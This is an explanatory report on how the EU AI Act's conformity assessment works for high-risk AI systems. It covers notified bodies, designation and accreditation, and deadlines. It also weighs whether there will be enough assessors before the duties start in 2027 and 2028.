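# Third-party assessment capacity for high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

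## How the European Union checks high-risk AI before sale

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules depend on the harm an AI system could do. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most systems. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall between these two groups. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives examples that include software that sorts job applications, software that scores exams, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

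A high-risk AI system must be checked against the Act's requirements before a company may sell it in the EU. For many of these systems, the developer does the check itself. For others, the Act requires a check by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised for the task and reported ("notified") to the Commission. It is uncertain whether enough notified bodies will be ready when the duties start.

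### From a toy to a face recognition system

A manufacturer that wants to sell a toy train in the EU has to show that it meets the safety requirements of EU toy law, a process called conformity assessment. The law states these requirements in general terms, for instance that small children must not be able to choke on parts of the toy. European standards bodies have turned such requirements into tests with numbers, such as how hard a tester must pull on a wheel to check that it will stay on. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and a manufacturer that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the law.

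If a manufacturer has followed harmonised standards that cover the whole toy, it may use internal control, which means assessing the toy itself and keeping the records on file. If no standard exists, or the manufacturer has followed only part of one, it must submit the toy to a notified body for third-party assessment. The notified body examines the design, tests a specimen and issues a certificate.

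Either way, the manufacturer then puts the letters CE on the toy. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix this marking, and by doing so the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity. Many buyers mistake the marking for an official seal of approval, but many products that carry it have never been examined by an outsider. A product with the marking can move freely through the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to the summary in EU Monitor's *Besluit 2008/768*.

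One example of an AI system is software that identifies people passing a camera by comparing their faces with a database, which lawyers call remote biometric identification. The company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, known as the provider, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act's definition of conformity assessment covers exactly these requirements, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act.

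The choice of procedure follows the same logic as for the toy. According to the amended provision in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, a provider that has applied harmonised standards to its biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body. A provider that has no standards to apply, or has applied them only in part, must go to a notified body. (Common specifications, a substitute that the Commission can adopt itself, count like standards here.)

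The notified body examines the provider's quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Under internal control, the provider examines both itself.

The demand for notified bodies depends partly on the supply of standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The rest were still in development, after the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Until more standards or common specifications are available, a provider of a biometric system cannot use internal control.

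### Who vouches for whom

The toy and the face recognition system have so much in common because both fall under the New Legislative Framework, a package of EU legislation from 2008 that gives product laws a common structure. Regulation 765/2008 sets the rules on accreditation and the general principles of the CE marking. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) gives lawmakers a template with standard definitions, duties for companies, and requirements for notified bodies, as well as a range of assessment procedures to choose from when they write a law for a given product.

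These procedures come as eight modules, labelled A to H. In module A, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself. In module H, a notified body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system and keeps it under surveillance. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, of the German accreditation body, have mapped which modules apply to which AI systems. They point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that the Act's third-party procedure largely mirrors H1, a variant of module H.

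Between the text of the law and the CE marking on a system there are six links:

| Link | What it does | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, set the requirements in general terms. | Taxpayers |
| Harmonised standard | The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC turn the requirements into technical detail at the Commission's request. | Mostly industry, which lends the experts and buys the standards, with some public money |
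| National accreditation body | It confirms that an assessment organisation is competent and impartial. | The organisations it accredits, through fees, with the state covering what fees do not |
| Notifying authority | It examines, designates and monitors notified bodies, and reports them to the Commission. | The member state |
| Notified body | It carries out third-party assessments and issues certificates. | The provider |
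| Provider | It builds the system, assesses it or has it assessed, affixes the CE marking and answers for the result. | Its customers |

Designation is the notifying authority's decision that an organisation may act as a notified body for stated types of system. Accreditation is a separate judgement that usually precedes and supports designation. A member state can skip accreditation, but it must then send the Commission and the other member states documentary evidence that the bodies it selected are competent.

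Accreditation bodies charge the assessment organisations they judge, and notified bodies charge the providers they judge. The 2008 rules shield accreditation bodies quite thoroughly from commercial pressure. Each member state has a single accreditation body, which is not-for-profit and may not compete with, advise or own shares in the organisations it accredits. The people who assess an organisation may not also decide whether to accredit it. Accreditation bodies also regularly evaluate their counterparts in other countries.

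Notified bodies are often private companies, and they compete for business because a provider may choose any that holds the right designation. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for leaving assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

The arrangement differs slightly for systems supervised by the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. These include most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. When one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which passes the work to a notified body that acts on the Commission's behalf. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the provider still pays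 the notified body directly.

Common accreditation rules exist so that member states can trust one another's certificates, as the European Union explained in the preamble to the 2008 regulation. A Portuguese provider can therefore use a Finnish notified body, so capacity should be measured across the EU. It also has to be measured separately for each type of AI system, because designation for AI in toys does not allow a body to assess emotion recognition software.

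### Two ways to become high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is an Annex III system regardless of who sells it. A listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. At present, only biometric systems can involve a notified body, and providers in the other seven areas use internal control.

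An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I of the Act, which lists existing EU product laws. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require a third-party assessment of that product. An AI component whose failure could injure a patient during robotic surgery is a clear example of a safety component. An AI feature that only makes a product more convenient to use does not count as one unless its failure would endanger somebody.

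Jacobs and colleagues object to the second condition because most of the product laws classify products by dangers unrelated to AI. If a manufacturer adds an AI safety component to a product that the older law treats as fairly harmless, the product's class stays the same, and the high-risk rules do not cover the AI system even if it has made the product more dangerous. Their description of the law seems right, but their mapping of procedures does not measure how many dangerous products the rules miss.

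Annex I has two sections. Section A now contains eleven entries, including the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products under these laws. The provider follows the product's usual conformity assessment, which also covers the AI requirements. If a system falls under Section A and also appears in Annex III, the product's procedure takes precedence.

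Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, such as cars, aircraft, ships and railways. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to these sectors. Instead, the Commission and the lawmakers have to write matching AI requirements into each sector's rules, which that sector's authorities and assessors then apply.

In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Many web pages and articles still describe machinery as a Section A product. The change removes machinery from the count of notified bodies that need a designation under the AI Act, but where machinery law requires an outside assessment, someone who understands AI will still have to do it.

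### The calendar and the capacity question

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The 2026 amendment postponed both, mainly because standards and national authorities were late. The dates that matter for assessors are now these:

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies start to apply |
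| 27 July 2026 | The amendment comes into force |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for Annex III systems start to apply |
| 28 January 2028 | Last day for notified bodies under Section A product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for Annex I products start to apply |

The rules for authorising assessors took effect more than two years before anyone must use one. This order is deliberate, because providers cannot obtain a required certificate if nobody is authorised to issue it.

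A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without a new assessment, as long as its design does not change significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) This exemption should reduce the first wave of applications, and it gives providers a reason to launch early. The reduction may not last, because a significant design change ends the exemption and software tends to change more often than toys do. A system that has already passed an assessment also needs a new one after any substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or a change to its intended purpose.

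A provider that uses internal control needs only its own staff and paperwork to meet these dates. If a provider needs a notified body, an organisation must first employ assessors with the right skills, and the notifying authority must designate that organisation for the type of system in question. The notified body must then complete its assessment before the duty applies, because from that day a new system without its certificate cannot go on sale.

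The steps run one after another, so their durations add up. In early December 2026, twelve months remained until the first date and twenty until the second. If designation took, hypothetically, eight months, an organisation that applied that December would have four months to finish its first biometric assessment. Even a notified body designated early will have a backlog if many providers apply at once, for example if it receives forty applications and can complete ten assessments a year.

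Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, made the same calculation for its own sector in May 2026. It expected designation to begin in early 2027 at best, leaving about a year and a half for both designation and assessment before August 2028, and thought these steps were unlikely to be finished in time. Its members would do this work and earn the fees, so they have an interest in simpler designation and later deadlines, but they have also been through a comparable change in medical device law. The amendment has since become law and gives notified bodies that already work under Section A product laws a temporary power to assess AI in those products, provided their existing authorisation covered certain requirements of the AI Act. This eases designation for medical devices but not for biometric systems, whose deadline is eight months earlier.

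## Which AI systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who checks a high-risk system before sale, based on whether a product law already covers the system, the use the provider sells it for, and whether European standards cover everything the Act requires of it.

A program that ranks job applicants never needs a notified body. A camera system that recognises banned fans at a stadium gate needs one while the standards are missing, and software that looks for tumours in images of tissue needs one whether or not the standards exist.

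| Type of system | Who checks it |
| --- | --- |
| Product under a Section A law, or a safety component of one | Whoever the product law names. This takes precedence if the system also appears in Annex III. |
| Product under a Section B law, or a safety component of one | The sector's own authorities and assessors, once the sector's rules contain AI requirements |
| Annex III, all areas except biometrics | The provider |
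| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications applied in full | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or applied in part | A notified body |
| The same, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public authority acting as the notified body |

### A hiring tool

Recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, so the company that sells the ranking program uses the internal control procedure. It checks its quality management system against the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

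This route is the same whether or not standards exist. Without them, the company has more trouble working out how accurate a program that ranks people should be, but it still decides for itself. It may pay an outside auditor for reassurance, but the audit would not replace its own assessment.

The check under internal control also happens only once. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a notified body keeps a biometric provider's quality management system under surveillance after certifying it, but that internal control has no equivalent.

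Under Article 43, the Commission can extend third-party assessment to the other seven areas of Annex III by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament and the Council can block. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors would therefore be a legal argument for leaving systems such as hiring tools and credit scoring under internal control.

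### A face recognition system without standards

The biometric entry in Annex III covers remote identification, categorization of people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition. It excludes systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone. The stadium system compares everyone who walks past with a list, so it is remote identification.

Its provider would like to use internal control but cannot, because most of the standards are still in development. Even when the standards are ready, the Commission can publish one with a restriction, and a notified body then has to assess the restricted part.

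For now, the provider has to apply to a notified body, however good its engineering and paperwork are. If the standards become available a year later, a competitor with an identical system can apply them in full, assess itself and start selling as soon as its file is complete.

When the customer is a police force, an immigration office or an asylum authority, the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems already on the market, acts as the notified body instead. For these uses, that is normally the national data protection authority, or the European Data Protection Supervisor for systems that the EU's own institutions use. Jacobs and colleagues do not study this exception, but it affects assessment capacity because it moves some of the most sensitive systems from private notified bodies to public offices, few of which are likely to have certified a product before. The same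 office may also later have to investigate a system it approved.

The AI Office is in charge of certain assessments under Article 75(1e), and these also mainly concern biometrics. The Office has authority over systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes AI in Annex I products and, in certain cases, systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves. Of the remaining systems, only biometric ones can need a notified body, such as emotion recognition software from a company that trained its own large model. Third-party checks of AI in very large online platforms and search engines will also usually be checks of biometric systems.

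The notified bodies that act for the Commission need the same designation as any other, so this adds no new capacity, and these applications will compete with the stadium system's application for the same assessors. The Commission can withdraw the task at once from a body that performs it badly. That protects quality, but the provider would presumably then have to wait for another body.

### Products follow their own law

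The tumour software is a medical device. EU device law sorts devices by risk into classes from I to III, and generally puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher. All devices in those classes need a notified body, except most custom-made ones. The software would need a notified body even if it contained no AI, and the same procedure must now also cover the AI Act's requirements.

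The other laws in Section A differ a good deal. Jacobs and colleagues went through them and recorded, for each category of product, which assessment procedures a manufacturer may choose. Some of the results:

| Product | Manufacturer may assess alone | Manufacturer needs an outside assessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifts, cableways, gas appliances | Never | Always |
| Medical devices | Most of class I, and most custom-made devices | Classes IIa, IIb and III |
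| Protective equipment | Category I, for minor risks | Categories II and III |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Some lower-risk groups | Higher-risk groups and protective systems |
| Toys | If harmonised standards cover the toy | Otherwise |
| Recreational boats | Some designs, in certain cases only with standards | Other designs |

Delays in AI standards make each assessment of a lift, or of a medical device in the upper classes, harder because the assessor has no agreed criteria to apply, but they do not change the number of assessments. For toys and some boats, delays can also change the number.

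A ride-on toy car might have a camera and an AI system that brakes before an obstacle. Toy standards cover its wheels, battery and sharp edges. Under toy law alone, a manufacturer that has followed all these standards could assess the car without an outside assessor.

The amended Article 43(3) contains two statements about such a manufacturer that are hard to reconcile. It states that AI does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, and that no manufacturer has to choose a third-party route only because its product contains a high-risk AI system. But it lets a manufacturer use the route without a third party only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. While those standards are missing, the toy company formally has a choice of procedure but cannot choose the one without a third party.

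The condition probably prevails, because it is specific and begins with the words "only if". On this reading, the promise that AI will not force anyone into a third-party procedure means that the self-assessment route reopens as soon as the standards exist. In the preamble, the European Union explains that manufacturers "could continue to rely on harmonised standards" to comply with both laws, which presupposes standards for both. The one AI standard published so far does not help, because it concerns quality management. The Act deals with that in a separate article, outside the requirements that the standards have to cover.

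Each month the standards are delayed, manufacturers who would otherwise not need an outside assessor stay in the queue for one. Some of them, like the toy company, may never have dealt with a notified body before. But if the missing standards all appeared in early 2028, part of the demand for assessments of toys and biometric systems would disappear within months, and an organisation that had hired assessors to meet it would lose that work. Notified bodies therefore have a reason to hire cautiously, even while providers complain that there are too few of these bodies.

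An AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. Toy law does not require one from a manufacturer that follows the standards, so on a strict reading the toy car's braking system is not high-risk and none of the requirements apply. Jacobs and colleagues argue that classification should instead assume the manufacturer applied no standards. Article 43(3) regulates only high-risk systems, and its rule about standards would have nothing to apply to if a product fell outside the high-risk category whenever its manufacturer could avoid third-party assessment by following standards. By their account, this interpretation makes the high-risk group considerably larger.

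This reading is based on the original text, but the amendment supports it. Lawmakers kept and expanded the rule about standards, and the preamble mentions products that contain a high-risk AI system and may still use a standards-based route. No court has confirmed this reading, and a toy company may argue for the other one.

The amendment also excludes products that need a third-party assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. Their AI components are no longer high-risk on that ground. Under radio equipment law, manufacturers may always assess health and safety themselves and need a notified body only for other requirements, chiefly the use of the radio spectrum. The amendment therefore probably excludes most radio equipment, including many connected household devices.

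### Do borrowed procedures suit AI?

The AI Act's own third-party procedure resembles module H1, a procedure in the product laws. Jacobs and colleagues found that module H1 is available only for lifts and cableways. Many other products go through procedures in which the notified body examines a specimen or each finished unit, but never looks at how the company works.

They consider this inadequate for AI. Unlike a gas boiler, an AI system that continues to learn may behave differently months after passing a test. Even a system that stays fixed can be so opaque that a single examination does not reveal how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. The provider's response to changes in the system's behaviour therefore matters as much as the test result, and an assessor can judge that response only by examining the organisation and returning later.

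This part of their criticism largely no longer applies. The original Act added a check of the technical documentation to the product procedures, but no audit of the quality management system. The Commission's proposal for the amendment would have added the audit and deleted the documentation check. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite gap, because an assessor might approve an organisation without testing its AI system. The final text requires both, along with continued surveillance of the quality system.

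The fix will take up more of assessors' time. A notified body that used to examine only a specimen of a protective helmet will have to audit the manufacturer's quality management for any helmet with a high-risk AI component, and return to check that the manufacturer still follows it. To limit duplication, the amendment lets a manufacturer include the AI part in the quality system it already runs under product law. It also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit particular AI requirements where a Section A law already gives equivalent protection. Those acts could shorten each assessment, but they would not reduce the number of products that need one.

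Jacobs and colleagues' objection to how product laws classify risk still holds, as does their objection about medical devices. Device law exempts custom-made devices other than class III implants from third-party assessment, even in the higher risk classes. Software made to order for one patient's treatment can therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, even though an error could kill the patient. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers overlooked this and want it corrected urgently. The case for doing so seems strong, although they give no figure for how many such devices contain AI. The correction would increase demand for assessors.

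### Machinery has moved, and medical devices may follow

Even after the move to Section B, machinery law has its own list of products that always need a notified body, including machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer that follows every standard still cannot assess such a machine alone.

Jacobs and colleagues note that the rule covers only self-evolving systems. A machine whose AI does not change its own behaviour may fall into a group where following standards is enough. Machinery manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards until machinery law has its own AI standards, so a delay in the AI Act's standards affects them too.

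Moving medical devices to Section B would probably matter more for capacity. The European Commission proposed this in December 2025, for both medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), as part of a proposal to simplify the rules for both groups, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the move would exempt AI-based devices from most of the AI Act's requirements and leave their oversight to device law.

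The idea has since been considered in two legislative files. The Parliament voted for the transfer by a large majority on 26 March 2026, during negotiations on the AI Act amendment, as Medical Device Network reported. The member states did not accept it. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement issued on the morning of the agreement, the device industry's association MedTech Europe noted with some disappointment that industrial AI had secured an exemption after sustained pressure from Germany, but medical devices had not.

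The question remains open while the device rules are being reformed. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform. The text largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The transfer, or something close to it, therefore seems to have survived the committee. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, and the member states have already refused the transfer once.

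Manufacturers argue that the transfer would end duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI-assisted pathology software for detecting cancer. The manufacturer must already demonstrate the software's clinical validity and manage its safety throughout its life, and the association says a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, argues in E-HEALTH-COM (2026) that device law would describe the entire assessment after the transfer, which should prevent contradictions between the two laws.

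Opponents of the move include Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines. Its paper *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations. The group does not believe that copying the AI requirements into device law would close the gap. Germany's medical association, the Bundesärztekammer, supports the reform's aims but asks for changes on devices that contain high-risk AI in its lobbying register entry, *Vorschläge zur Regulierung von Medizinprodukten mit KI* (2026).

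Under the AI Act as amended, the same notified body checks the device and its AI in one assessment, with no separate procedure. This weakens the industry's argument about duplication. Device law also lacks explicit requirements on matters such as training data and bias, which clinical evidence covers only partly. Duplication is a more serious problem for the notified bodies, which need a second designation to do work that overlaps with what they already do.

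The loss of protection from a transfer would depend on what replaces the AI requirements and when. For machinery, the lawmakers specified which requirements the Commission has to carry over and set a date. A device reform that did both would answer much of Health Action International's objection. Without those provisions, a notified body would still assess the tumour software in August 2028 but would have no duty to examine it against the AI Act.

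The device reform could also reduce demand for outside assessors by changing how software is classified. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to change the classification rules for software in device law. Any software that ended up in the lowest class would normally need no notified body, so its status as a medical device would no longer make it high-risk under the AI Act.

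### Systems already on sale, and systems that change

Article 111(2) exempts models already on sale. If the provider installs the stadium system at one ground in November 2027, it can still sell the same model to other grounds in 2029 without a certificate.

The preamble is slightly stricter than the article about what ends the exemption. Under the preamble, the exemption holds as long as the design "remains unchanged", but the article, which is binding, refers to significant changes. Neither explains what a significant change is for software. Fixing a bug is surely not one, and replacing the recognition model with a new architecture surely is. The case that matters for many providers, retraining the existing model on new faces every three months, lies somewhere in between.

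A provider that launches early to avoid waiting for a notified body also has good reason to change its system as little as possible afterwards. Some systems will therefore stay in use for years without any assessment under the Act, and their providers may put off improvements, possibly including safety improvements.

Face recognition systems that police forces install before December 2027 must comply by August 2030, when the exemption for public authorities ends. The public bodies that act as notified bodies for the police are therefore likely to face a second wave of assessments.

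A system that has already passed an assessment needs a new one if it is substantially modified (Article 43(4)). Suppose the stadium provider adds a function that flags people who look aggressive. This gives the system a new purpose, so the provider has to go back to a notified body. If the company behind the hiring tool adds a function that decides on promotions, it also has to repeat its assessment, but it does so itself.

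The provider of a certified biometric system must report changes that could affect compliance to the notified body that issued the certificate. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not require a new assessment if the provider described them in the documentation at the first assessment. A provider can therefore avoid later applications by stating at the outset how it will retrain the system and how far its performance may change, though this gives the notified body more to examine in the first assessment.

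A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, also becomes its provider and must arrange its assessment. Because the customer may know little about how the system works, the amendment requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general software will probably include this statement in their terms, and a customer that ignores it would have to arrange the assessment without the supplier's documentation.

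### How many systems this comes to

In its 2021 impact assessment, published with the first draft of the Act, the European Commission assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. This is the best-known figure, but the Commission chose it to estimate costs, before lawmakers had settled the list of high-risk uses or added the exception for systems that pose no significant risk.

Surveys have produced higher shares. In the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), the German initiative appliedAI and partner organisations asked 113 European AI start-ups how they would classify their own products, and 33 per cent expected them to be high-risk. The start-ups chose whether to answer, and those worried about the law had the most reason to do so. They were also classifying their products under a draft of the Act.

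In 2023 appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent not, and could not classify the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share could be between 18 and 58 per cent, depending on how many of the unclear systems are high-risk. The sample consisted of business applications that appliedAI had selected, so it does not represent the market. The large unclear group still shows how much classification depends on the interpretation of a few definitions.

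All three figures are poor guides to the demand for assessors because they include hiring tools, exam software and credit scoring. Most Annex III systems will never need a notified body, so the share of high-risk systems could double with almost no change in that demand.

Counts of medical devices give a closer estimate, since most diagnostic software needs assessment by a notified body. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021) found 240 CE-marked AI-based devices that entered the European market between 2015 and 2020. Europe had no complete public register of devices, so they compiled the list from other public sources and probably missed some. Many of those devices entered the market under older rules, which allowed more software to be sold without a notified body's assessment.

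In radiology alone, Antonissen and colleagues (2025) counted 173 commercially available AI products with a CE marking, from 90 companies. A count published in 2021 had found 100. If the counts were about as far apart as their publication dates, the market grew by about eighteen products a year. Companies also withdrew some products, so the number of new ones must have been higher.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the work. An assessment covers the company's quality management system, which is audited, and the product's technical documentation. If all the radiology products in the later count needed an AI assessment, notified bodies would face about 90 audits and 173 sets of technical documentation. Article 111(2) would exempt most of these products at first, so in August 2028 assessors would receive only new and significantly changed products. For devices in the middle risk classes,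 device law also lets notified bodies check a sample of the documentation, which would reduce the load further if they may treat the AI requirements the same way. However, radiology is only one field of medicine, and the later count is already old for such a fast-moving market.

None of these sources includes a count of biometric systems, which face the earlier deadline and have no existing group of notified bodies to assess them. Providers will have to register Annex III systems in an EU database, which should eventually provide a count, but it will fill up only as the rules begin to apply. Until then, any estimate of demand for biometric assessments has to start from a guess about how many companies sell such systems in Europe and how many of them will launch before December 2027 to avoid the queue.

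## How an organisation becomes authorised to assess AI

If a testing company in Leipzig that certifies protective gloves and pressure vessels wants to assess face recognition systems, a German authority must examine and designate it before it can issue certificates under the AI Act. The Commission and the other member states also get a chance to object before then. Articles 28 to 31 set out the procedure.

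| Step | Time limit in the law | Experience so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The member state names a notifying authority | 2 August 2025 | Most states missed it, Germany by almost a year |
| The organisation obtains accreditation, if it wants to | None | No figures for AI |
| The organisation applies for designation | None for newcomers, 28 January 2028 for existing product bodies | No public count of applications |
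| The notifying authority examines the applicant | None | No figures for AI; often more than a year for medical devices |
| The authority notifies the Commission, and others may object | Two weeks for objections if the applicant is accredited, two months if not | No known case |
| The Commission settles any objection | "Without delay" | No known case |
| The Commission adds the body to its public list | None, but the list must be up to date | No known case |

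The examination is probably the longest step, and the Act sets no time limit for it.

### From the member state to the Commission's list

A notifying authority needs enough staff who understand information technology, AI and law, including fundamental rights. The people who examine an applicant may not also decide on its designation. In the letter *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (late June 2025), the European Commission's official in charge of digital policy asked every government how its authority would meet these conditions. He also asked whether the state had delegated the examination to its national accreditation body, which the Act allows.

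The deadline passed five weeks later. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many governments first needed parliament to pass a law, and some had not announced which authority they would choose.

A missing authority is a bigger problem for assessors than for providers. A provider can hire a notified body from any member state, but a testing company in Vienna has to apply in Austria, which had not appointed an authority by June 2026. The company could set up a subsidiary in Finland and apply there, but the subsidiary would have to meet all the requirements itself.

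In its application, the Leipzig company describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it considers itself competent to assess. It attaches an accreditation certificate, if it has one, and documents on any designations it holds under other EU laws. Without a certificate, it must supply all the evidence the authority needs to check its competence and independence.

If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool. The company may start work if the period for objections ends and nobody has objected. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the member state and the company, then decides whether the authorisation is justified.

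The duties for biometric systems begin on 2 December 2027. For an applicant to be authorised by then, its authority must notify the Commission by 18 November if the applicant is accredited, or by 2 October if it is not. Even then, the applicant would start its first assessment on the day its customers already need a certificate.

Accreditation therefore saves about six weeks at this stage. Obtaining it may well take longer, so the main benefit comes earlier, when the authority can rely on the accreditation body's work instead of examining everything itself.

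### What the authority has to examine

Article 31 requires a notified body to be a legal entity in a member state, with sound procedures, suitable cybersecurity and, in most cases, liability insurance. It must also be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors. The competence requirements are the hardest to meet in a new field.

A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Leipzig company's engineers know how to test whether a glove resists acid. To assess the stadium system, the company also needs somebody who can judge, for instance, whether the provider tested it on enough faces of different ages and skin colours.

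The company may subcontract some of this work if the provider agrees, but it remains responsible for the result. It also needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate its subcontractors' work. For example, it could not hire a university laboratory to test the face recognition model and then simply copy the laboratory's conclusion into a certificate.

The article does not specify how many staff an organisation needs, or what degree or how many years of experience they must have. Medical device law, by contrast, requires people who review products to have a relevant degree and four years of professional experience. The AI Act's flexibility makes sense, since few people have spent four years assessing AI systems against legal requirements. But each authority decides how much knowledge is enough, and a certificate from the most lenient country is valid in all the others.

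To limit such differences, the Act requires notifying authorities to develop their procedures together. They have a standing sub-group for this in the AI Board, the committee where member states coordinate their work on the Act. The AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups* advised states that had not yet designated an authority to send someone from the body they expected to choose.

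### What accreditation adds

Accreditation bodies such as Germany's DAkkS judge assessment organisations against a family of international standards, four of which matter for the AI Act:

- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that audit and certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing and calibration laboratories.

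The right standard depends on the work, because an organisation that only audits how a company manages quality needs different skills from one that also assesses the company's product.

Neither the EU nor any member state has set a standard for the AI Act's own third-party procedure, which applies to biometric systems. European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, has named ISO/IEC 17065 as its preferred standard. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it chose this standard because the procedure involves "more than just a QMS audit" (an audit of the quality management system), as the assessor also examines the AI system's technical documentation. The choice is not legally binding, but it gives accreditation bodies a common starting point.

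The association also prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for most of the procedures in the product laws. The main exception is module H, the assessment of a whole quality system. There it often prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, with an added requirement that auditors know enough about the product to make professional judgements about it. In three other cases it prefers ISO/IEC 17020, without further conditions.

These exceptions matter because the assessment of AI in a Section A product now always includes both the quality management system and the technical documentation. A body accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1 for recreational boats has shown that it can audit a boatyard and that it understands boats. The notifying authority cannot tell from this accreditation whether the body can evaluate an AI collision warning, so somebody has to examine that separately.

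The same is true to some extent of all four standards. The editions that Jacobs and colleagues cite date from 2012 to 2017, and they require competent staff without specifying what an AI assessor must know. An accredited body is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 31 only where the standards cover them. The accreditation body or the notifying authority must still decide what knowledge of AI to require.

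### How to judge assessors who have never done the job

An accreditation body usually checks an applicant's procedures and staff records, then watches the applicant's assessors at work. Watching them is difficult under the AI Act because no organisation may carry out a real third-party assessment before it is designated. The accreditation body also needs people who understand AI, and it has to recruit them from the same small group as the applicants and the AI companies.

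One way around this is a trial in which a provider could volunteer its face recognition system and the applicant would carry out the whole assessment, without issuing a certificate, while the accreditation body watched. The provider would learn where its documentation was weak, which might be reason enough to take part.

The accreditation body could also prepare a file containing deliberate mistakes. The file might describe a face recognition system that appears very accurate only because its developers tested it on photographs of people who were also in the training data. A competent assessor should notice this. If several applicants assessed the same file, the accreditation body could compare their findings, much as laboratories compare their measurements of identical samples.

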